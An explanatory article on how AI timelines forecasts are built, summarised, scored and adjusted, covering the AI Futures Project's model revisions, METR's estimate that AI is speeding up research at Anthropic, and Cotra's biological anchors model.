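# How forecasters adjust AI timelines models, and what calibration evidence says about the adjustments

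## What do a timelines forecast, a model's output and calibration mean?

An AI timelines forecast gives the probability that AI will reach a defined level of ability, called the milestone, by each of several future dates. The milestone might be an AI that can replace a company's programmers, or one that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. People want these forecasts for planning, because a law or a safety method that takes ten years to prepare is little help if the milestone arrives in three.

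The practice is several decades old. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computing power to forecast human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Since 2001, Shane Legg, who later founded DeepMind, has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI, describes both histories in the documentation of its quantitative timelines model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to fully automate AI research will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They put the chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

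### The curve and its summary numbers

Moravec named a date. Legg gave a probability for a date, which is one point on a curve. A full forecast gives the probability that the milestone will happen by each date. This cumulative curve never falls as the dates get later, but it may stay below 100% because the milestone may never happen.

A percentile is the date at which the curve reaches a given probability. The 10th percentile is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving. At the median, or 50th percentile, that chance is 50%. At the 90th percentile, there is still a 10% chance that the milestone arrives later or never. The mode is the most likely year of arrival, when the curve climbs most steeply.

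A forecast from 2023 shows how far apart these numbers can lie. Tom Davidson, working for the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model of when AI could readily perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which he called AGI, for artificial general intelligence. The model's results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives these dates for his own assumptions:

| Probability that AGI has arrived | Date |
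|---|---|
| 1% | early 2025 |
| 10% | early 2029 |
| 20% | early 2032 |
| 50% | early 2043 |
| 80% | mid-2070 |
| 90% | 2100 or later |

The dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the shape is typical. The curve gains ten percentage points between early 2029 and early 2032, or more than three points a year. Over the next eleven years it gains an average of 2.7 points a year, and after the median it gains barely one point a year. So the mode falls in or near the period from 2029 to 2032, roughly a decade before the median. "Most likely around 2030" and "even odds by 2043" could therefore both describe this forecast. The mean, 2051, is later still, and it depends on the date assigned to cases in which AGI never comes.

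The lopsidedness arises because a milestone that is still ahead cannot arrive before today, which limits how much earlier than forecast it can be. But it can arrive decades later than forecast if a single assumption about how much computing power it takes is wrong.

Mixing up the summary numbers has already misled newspaper readers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set most of their *AI 2027* scenario in that year, and a note they added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model in December 2025, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the date the new model gives when every input is set to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a fairer comparison, in which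 Kokotajlo's median for AI on a par with top experts moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, a delay of two to three years.

### How a model produces a curve

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model simple enough to run by hand. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its central quantity is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. The model assumes that uplift minus one (the gain over working without AI) doubles at a steady rate. Write *U*₀ for uplift today, *U*\* for uplift at the milestone and *d* for the doubling time. The wait is then

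*T* = *d* × log₂[(*U*\* − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1)].

Kokotajlo's central guesses were an uplift of 2x today and 20x at the milestone, with a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the run ends in May 2028.

Those inputs are all uncertain, and the date is sensitive to them. The same calculation gives November 2027 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff. It gives spring 2030 with a present uplift of 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound.

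Trying a few alternative input values by hand shows that the date could move, but not how likely each change is. To estimate that, modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. They replace each input with a probability distribution over its possible values. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the date on which the milestone is reached, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that reach the milestone by the end of 2028 is the model's probability that it will be reached by then. Doing the same count for every date gives the full probability curve.

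Davidson's table came from this procedure, with more elaborate inputs. As *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains, his model builds on an older one with three uncertain quantities: the computation needed to train AGI with today's methods, the rate at which better algorithms lower that requirement, and the rate at which the largest training runs grow. The older model allowed some probability that no amount of computation would be enough. 11% of Davidson's simulations had not reached full automation of the economy by 2100, so his curve for that event is at 89% in that year.

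Running a model once with every input set to its median can give a different result from the median of a full simulation. Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. The median for each stage is two years, so the run with median inputs gives four years. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years, so the median total is seven. It is higher because five of the nine combinations include at least one six-year stage, even though each stage has only a one-in-three chance of taking that long.

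The gap between the two kinds of date varies. The simplest extrapolation by Lifland and colleagues gives July or September 2027 for full automation of AI research, depending on whether it includes uncertainty in the inputs. In its account of its earlier forecasts, the group warns that the difference between the two dates is sometimes significant and lists them in separate columns.

### Model output and all-things-considered forecast

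A model's output is the distribution over dates that follows from a stated set of assumptions. It reflects only the uncertainty that the model's builder included. If the equations leave out a possible shortage of training data, running the simulation more times will not correct the omission.

What a forecaster believes will happen can differ from their model's output. The AI Futures Project calls its members' predictions about the world, after any changes they make to the model output, "all-things-considered forecasts". In August 2026, the model output of one member, Brendan Halstead, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. An adjustment like his can be judged on its direction, its size and the reason for it.

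Human judgement also enters before any adjustment, because a model's forecast always depends on someone's inputs as well as on the model itself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland use the same equations but prefer different settings, so they get different curves.

### Calibration and sharpness

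Whether to trust the model output or the adjusted forecast depends partly on their track records, and the basic property of a good track record is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the statistical literature, describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, so nobody can judge it from the forecasts alone.

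A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the same chance of rain every day, equal to the long-run average for the season, will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Such forecasts lack sharpness, the concentration of a forecast on few possibilities. For a date forecast, a natural measure of sharpness is the number of years between the 10th and 90th percentiles. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares a forecaster who uses climate averages with an idealised one who has a numerical weather model. Both are calibrated, and they differ in sharpness only because they have different information. Similarly, an AI timelines forecaster with a narrow curve is implicitly claiming to know something that a forecaster with a wide curve does not.

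Statisticians commonly follow a principle that Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues set out in 2007, which is to make forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) notes that everyone wants calibration, but some question whether sharpness is also needed. The case for sharpness seems strong for timelines, because a forecast spread from next year to the next century gives a planner very little to act on, even if the forecaster is well calibrated.

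### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in one number. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. Lower is better for both. Take one forecaster who gives an event 70% and another who gives it 95%:

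| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log score if it happens | Log score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The bolder forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.0875 if the event happens and worse by 0.4125, nearly five times as much, if it doesn't. Going to 95% therefore improves the average score only if such events happen more than 82.5% of the time. Under the logarithmic score the threshold is about 85%, because that rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 100% to an event that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 1 and a logarithmic score of infinity.

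Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the minimum is at *p* = *q*. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) gives the general definition, which covers whole distributions as well as single probabilities, and reserves "strictly proper" for rules under which only the true distribution attains the best expected score. With a true probability of 70%, the honest forecaster in the table has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and the one who says 95% has an expected score of 0.27. Exaggerating can still earn a better score on any single question, and in this example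 it would do so 70% of the time.

### Why one milestone is not enough

Suppose AI fully automates AI research in October 2027. A forecaster who had given this a 60% chance of happening by the end of that year scores better than one who had given it 20%. The first forecaster gave the outcome three times the probability, which is some evidence that their picture of the world was better. But one event is almost no evidence about calibration, which concerns how often events given the same probability happen. The outcome is consistent with a forecaster whose 60% events happen 60% of the time, and with one whose 60% events nearly always happen.

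Short track records are misleading when the events being forecast are rare. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, considers a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or similar catastrophe. Such an event takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until it does, people who predict roughly 0% have a better record than people who correctly predict 2%. The chance of ten years without one is 82%, so after a decade those who predicted roughly 0% will probably be ahead. For a long time, it was also safe to forecast that nothing dramatic would happen in AI in a given year.

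The obvious remedy is to ask many questions that resolve within a year or two, such as questions about benchmark scores, company revenues or particular mathematical problems. But the answers tend to rise and fall together, because a jump in investment or a better training method can improve results on dozens of tests at once, and a chip shortage can hold them all down.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year AI progress is either fast, with probability two thirds, or slow. Each of 20 milestones has a 90% chance of happening in a fast year and a 30% chance in a slow one. Before the year begins, the right probability for each milestone is therefore 70%, and a forecaster who gives 70% to all of them is perfectly calibrated. Yet in a fast year about 18 will happen, so the forecasts will look much too low, and in a slow year about six will, so they will look much too high. The tally will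 rarely be near 14, the number a naive check would compare it with.

When every pair of *n* questions has correlation *ρ*, their average carries about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent questions. In the example *ρ* is 0.38, so the 20 questions are equivalent to about two and a half independent ones. A thousand questions from the same year would still be equivalent to fewer than three. Questions from other years, and questions whose answers depend on different causes, would add more information.

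*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, during the year. When an event given a 5% chance happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Twenty such misses in a single year might all come from one mistake about the pace of progress, but errors in the same direction year after year are harder to excuse.

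So the evidence on calibration has to come from sets of shorter-range questions, ideally spread over several years, and even then it does not automatically apply to a milestone years away. Sempere sees a warning sign in how two groups of good short-range forecasters disagreed about the longer run. His own group, Samotsvety, was relatively bullish about transformative change from AI, while the forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its survey on existential risk were more bearish.

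### Checking forecasts of dates

Yes-or-no questions leave much of a date forecast untested. A fuller check is to find the percentile of the forecaster's curve at which the outcome fell. AGI arriving in early 2032 would fall at the 20th percentile of Davidson's 2023 curve, and AGI arriving in 2043 would fall at the 50th. Statisticians call this number the probability integral transform. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) explains that if outcomes behave like draws from the forecasts, the percentiles will be spread evenly between 0 and 100.

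If the percentiles cluster at the low end, events keep happening sooner than the forecaster expected. The curves are too narrow if the percentiles cluster at both ends, and too wide if they cluster in the middle. The standard test also requires the percentiles to be independent of one another, so correlated questions are a problem here too.

The same check works for quantities. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used estimates by the independent evaluator METR to infer that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had given a speed-up that large by that month less than a 4% chance, so the outcome fell above the 96th percentile. A calibrated forecaster should see an outcome that high in about one forecast out of 25. The outcome is itself uncertain, since METR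 would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The other authors' model-based distributions missed by more, but the misses count as roughly one because the same unexpected acceleration caused them all.

Calibration is harder to check for forecasts of dates because early arrivals are observed first. On Davidson's curve, the end of 2026 falls between the 1st and 10th percentiles. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave that same curve to a hundred unrelated milestones, a handful would have arrived by now, all at low percentiles. Anyone who looked only at those would wrongly conclude that the forecaster's dates were far too late. A fair check also has to include the milestones that have not arrived, each recorded as above the percentile its curve has reached so far.

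## How have the builders of one timelines model departed from its output?

Few forecasters publish their own forecasts alongside a model's output. The AI Futures Project has done so repeatedly since April 2025, usually giving a reason for each difference. Its members have adjusted the model's output in both directions, and in November 2026 they had a large surprise that is relevant to whether those adjustments were wise.

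### From coding tasks to superintelligence

The group has revised its model several times, but the version it released in December 2025 set the pattern. The AI Futures Project says the calculation starts with the trend in AI time horizons, as measured by METR. An AI's time horizon is the length of the coding tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Forecasters can get a first estimate of when an Automated Coder will arrive by guessing the time horizon it would need and extending the trend to that point. Kokotajlo initially guessed three years of human work, at an 80% success rate.

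The next step is to adjust the trend for changes in the rate of growth. Computing power and research staff may grow more slowly once companies run short of chips, money or recruits, which would delay the milestone, while AI that helps with research would bring it forward. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length in effect has an infinite time horizon. Switching from Kokotajlo's preferred curve to a plain exponential, with his other December 2025 inputs unchanged, put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later.

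Coding is only part of research, so the model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Taste largely determines how long it takes to get from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can do all of a company's AI research without people. During this stage, a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow research however fast the coding is.

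Finally, the model simulates AI improving itself. When taste is the only thing improving, the pace of progress depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes AI more or less time than the one before. If each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, an endless series of doublings takes 1 / (1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times as long as the first, and progress accelerates until it reaches some limit on intelligence. If each takes 1.2 times as long, progress from this source slows down. The group's April 2025 model was close to the first case at its median settings. The December model's median was the second case, though doublings got shorter in 38% of its simulations, and growing computing power adds to progress in all of them. A very rough conversion from research ability to general ability then gives dates for superintelligence and for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least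 as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### April 2025: a delay for unknown errors

The model that accompanied *AI 2027* was cruder. Its main milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI as productive as a company's coding staff would be with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. Lifland's median for this was 2030, later than the model's output of December 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 account, he chose a later date because he thought the model might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or leave things out, and because the other methods and rules of thumb he consulted generally pointed to later dates.

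That was an allowance for errors he could not identify, and over the following months the group found several. With median inputs and time horizons growing faster than exponentially, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the rebuilt one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a lower estimate of how much AI would contribute to research before the milestone. The old equations implicitly assumed that better algorithms do not get harder to find, so AI that doubled research output would permanently double the rate of progress. A bug in the interpolation between present-day AI and the superhuman coder also exaggerated how useful intermediate systems would be. The other three years came in roughly equal parts from new input estimates, slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and limits on computing power for experiments,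 which the old model had ignored.

Lifland wrote in December 2025 that he was glad he had pushed his forecast later, because 2030 now looked more accurate than December 2028. All the main corrections had moved the forecast later. Corrections could also move a forecast earlier, since a model can leave out things that speed AI up as easily as things that slow it down.

### December 2025: later coding, faster takeoff

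He made the same kind of adjustment to the new model. With his inputs, its median for the Automated Coder was late 2030 and its 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085. Unknown errors were again a main reason, although he allowed less for them because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. The median moved by about a year and a half both times, but this added roughly 40% to the old model's predicted wait and roughly 30% to the new one's. The 90th percentile moved much further, by 23 years, which makes sense if the doubt is about the whole approach, because a mistaken approach could leave the milestone decades away.

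Lifland's other main reason was that the model assumes progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. He guessed that modelling data separately would lengthen timelines a bit, at least when developers cannot rely fully on synthetic data.

Lifland adjusted the TED-AI forecast in the opposite direction. In January 2026 his median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. That left two and a half years between his medians for the two milestones, compared with about five and a half in the model. He thought the model's takeoff, the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence, was too slow because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Hardware takes longer to respond than software, so this omission mattered more over three years than over one. He raised the chance of getting from an Automated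 Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, but the chance within one year only from 26% to 30%.

Lifland thought that unknown errors would, on balance, make takeoff slower too, but he gave more weight to omissions he could name. His two adjustments are consistent, but they show that knowing a model may be wrong is not enough to tell a forecaster which way to adjust it.

Kokotajlo was at first unsure whether to be more or less bullish than the model. His intuition was that the Automated Coder could not be more than five years away, and he had come to trust such intuitions because they had worked well in an earlier scenario of his. He also had private information that pointed to shorter timelines. But he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's time horizons and felt that caution meant leaning later. A cruder method, extrapolating revenue, gave a date in the early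 2030s. The leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031.

In the end he kept the model's median but widened both tails, in effect doubting the model without judging whether its forecast was too early or too late. He gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

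The next change was to the model's inputs. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Both forecasters had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the time horizon he required from three years to one. Such changes alter the model's output itself, so they do not count as adjustments. But the distinction is hard to draw when the inputs are partly guesses, because a forecaster who dislikes a date can change either the input or the output.

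### August 2026: three ways of anchoring the date

By August the group wanted alternatives to time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, based on coding uplift and revenue. The revenue method fits the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its AI's capabilities, then extends the curve to a guess at what a company would earn when it had just built an Automated Coder. Each author weighted the three methods, with the most weight on uplift, and the model mixed the results.

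The authors then made their adjustments. Their all-things-considered forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assumed no deliberate slowdown, were:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are 40 years apart. They agreed that the milestone could be very near, but disagreed about how long it might take if current trends broke down.

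Kokotajlo hardly adjusted the output. He moved it one month earlier because Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was running at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Although he had widened the model's distribution in December, he now narrowed it slightly because all three anchors gave him nearly the same date.

The agreement among the three anchors is weaker evidence than it looks. All three feed into the same equations for everything else, and one person chose the inputs for all of them, so a shared mistake could make them agree closely on a wrong date. Kokotajlo had not worked out the results in advance, and the group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but it acknowledged that unconscious bias towards existing views was possible.

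Halstead was forecasting with the model for the first time, and several of his reasons for departing from its output pointed to earlier dates. The model did not use research taste as evidence about timing, although Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on research-taste tasks in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research. The projections of computing power were eight months old, and he now expected companies to spend more. He weighed these reasons against the possibility that AI's reliability and judgement would improve more slowly than its technical skill and so hold coding back, and against the usual unknown unknowns.

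On balance, his adjustments moved the forecast later. He lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The chance of arrival between those dates stayed at about 20%, so nearly all the probability he removed from the years before 2030 went to the years after 2035. This almost doubled the chance that an Automated Coder won't arrive by January 2035. The first cut will improve his Brier score on average if such milestones arrive by the forecast date less than 65% of the time, the midpoint between 60% and 70%.

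For the takeoff, Halstead changed the simulated runs themselves. To allow for AI that speeds up hardware production, he capped each run's time from Automated Coder to TED-AI at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. He also imposed a six-month minimum with 25% probability, because real research may include sequential steps that an idealised model leaves out.

Lifland again delayed the Automated Coder for unknown errors and data shortages, and repeated that his delay in 2025 had been right.

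### November 2026: keeping the runs that fit

The surprise came less than three months later, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

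The main measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold, the figure Lifland and his co-authors used.

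Outsiders cannot check the attribution to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR reports that most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative was redacted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, points out that the redactions include the reasons for crediting AI. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

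A 1.7-fold or twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a far larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger for a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from more training computation as well as better algorithms, so if computation stays on trend, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and experiments stay on trend, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as effective. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

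Even Kokotajlo's model output had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. The group did not have time to rebuild the model, so Lifland and colleagues kept its equations and input distributions and discarded every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate. What remains is the model's answer to a conditional question: if AI is already speeding progress up this much, when does SAR arrive? They set the result beside several simpler extrapolations:

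| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Existing model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

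The filtered model's date was only three months away. It was earlier than the others partly because automation could accelerate research further in it, and partly because the runs that passed the filter were unusual. In the median one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the dates later, because the runs that fitted both months had less explosive growth.

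Filtering is a sound way to update on evidence if the model is roughly right, because the runs that match the observation show which inputs could have produced it. But fewer than 4% of the runs from Kokotajlo's distribution match, so the new forecast depends on the combinations of inputs he had thought least likely. If the speed-up came from something the model lacks, filtering can't identify it, and the remaining runs may match November's figure for the wrong reason.

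The model's builders did not adopt February 2027 as their own forecast. They said only that SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027 and that TED-AI might too. In August, even Kokotajlo had given SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The builders describe METR's report as the biggest single influence on the change in their forecasts.

The model's builders tried several changes to its inputs and equations to explain why it had been too slow, but reached no strong conclusion. One possible explanation, based on the surviving runs, is that research taste improved faster than the inputs allowed. This would fit the test results Halstead mentioned in August, when he noted that the model did not use taste as a sign of how close automation was.

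### Was the November correction too large?

More computation for experiments could also explain the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a large part of the cause, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that it did not rule out growth in computation for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computation relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Companies also have good reason to give more computation to researchers who have become more productive. Tadepalli therefore expects experiments to have contributed about as much to the speed-up as AI's help with the work.

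He also doubts the staff's reports. In an earlier analysis, he found that making each researcher seven times as fast would explain most of METR's figure. But he calculates that, in the same framework, Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. This assumes that a sevenfold speed-up of each person is worth 49 (7²) times as many people, so about 2% of the researchers with AI could match the full staff without it. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. Under the same assumption, that answer implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold per researcher and an overall acceleration of 1.10- to 1.12-fold.

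OpenAI asked its researchers about the gain over an older AI model, so their answers understate the gain over working with no AI. The answers also may not hold for Anthropic. Still, the gap between 1.1 and 1.7 is wide enough to matter for the filter, because if AI's true contribution was nearer 1.1, the builders discarded the runs that best matched reality.

Tadepalli's other main objection concerns TED-AI. METR studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, and people who expect long timelines often accept that AI will do this. They doubt that automating AI research would quickly lead to expertise in everything else, because other fields may need data that nobody can collect fast. METR's report contains no evidence on whether it would, so the TED-AI forecast depends more on the model's assumptions than the SAR forecast does.

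The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the update but doubts its size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier because of what OpenAI and Anthropic were already reporting. If he is right, part of November's jump made up for evidence that forecasters had given too little weight.

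### Did the adjustments make the forecasts better?

Lifland's favourable verdict on his April 2025 delay relied on the rebuilt model, which put the superhuman coder years later than the old one had. The November forecasts are evidence against that verdict. A superhuman coder is a step on the way to SAR, so if SAR arrives in 2027, the coder should arrive by then too. That would be at least a year before the model's date of December 2028 and more than two years before Lifland's 2030, so his adjustment would have made the error larger. The old model would have come closer despite a bug and a mistaken assumption about diminishing returns.

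The same reasoning counts against Lifland's second delay and Halstead's cut to the chance of an Automated Coder before 2030. It favours Lifland's earlier date for TED-AI and the extra probability Kokotajlo gave to very early dates. As of November, the adjustments for a specific omission in the takeoff look better than the general allowances for unknown errors, though there are too few of either to support a rule.

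These comparisons are all between forecasts, because nobody has yet seen a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder or a SAR. Those are also three different milestones. The forecasts' conditions differ too, because the group made clear only in August 2026 that it was assuming no deliberate slowdown. The verdict on Lifland's caution in 2025 reversed within a year, and that caution will look sensible again if 2028 passes without an Automated Coder.

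His longer record gives some reason to doubt the wisdom of generally leaning towards later dates. In 2021 his median for transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution's, was 2060. He was allowing for the likelihood that people who work on AI safety are unusually inclined to expect it soon. According to the AI Futures Project, he then badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and moved his median to 2050 in July 2022. By April 2025 his median for AGI was 2031, after five revisions in a row towards earlier dates. A forecaster who is using the evidence fully should not be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so a run like that suggests he was updating too slowly. But his next two revisions, in July and November 2025, were towards later dates, and real flaws caused them.

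Only one quantity the group forecast, the speed-up at Anthropic, has since been estimated from data, and the model was too slow. The group adjusted the dates of milestones but gave no separately adjusted probability for the speed-up. If Lifland and Halstead had applied their delays to it too, they would presumably have given the 1.7-fold figure an even lower probability than their versions of the model did.

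## Do people agree with a model that is fed their own estimates?

Because the AI Futures Project's members choose their model's inputs, its output is hard to separate from their own beliefs. A 2022 forecasting tournament makes it easier to compare a model's output with people's beliefs. Participants forecast some of a model's inputs as separate questions, and analysts then ran the model with their answers. Participants also answered a survey directly about the model's subject.

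The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical and economic, and 89 were experts on AI or other existential risks. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, but that Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model gives about 35% with the superforecasters' own estimates as inputs.

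### The biological anchors model

Cotra circulated the model in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy. It treats computing power as the main constraint on AI. It estimates when a developer could first afford to train a single AI model that would transform the economy if many copies of it were at work.

The first step is to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and compared several ways of counting the computation needed to produce something like it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives the median and the weight for each:

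| Basis of the estimate | Median number of arithmetic operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
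| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the AI made it better or worse. If that takes years of experience, training needs far more computation.

The other steps forecast when a developer could afford the required computation. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount required every two to three and a half years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. For any given year, the model calculates the probability that a developer could buy enough computation to meet that year's requirement. Cotra's best-guess inputs gave probabilities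 of about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

### What the 46% measures

The 46% is the probability that enough computation will be affordable by 2050. Cotra told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she used this as a proxy for the probability that someone will have built transformative AI by then. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if several specialised systems together transformed the economy before anyone could train a single general one. It could arrive later if developers had the computation but lacked the data or training environments.

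In her report, she expected the model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the first few years, when there would be little time to build datasets or satisfy regulators. She expected it to understate the chance by about 2075, because researchers would probably have found another route by then. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she did not know which error would be larger, so she used the output as a rough timeline. She barely adjusted the model's median, moving it from 2052 to 2050. According to Epoch AI, she chose a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision.

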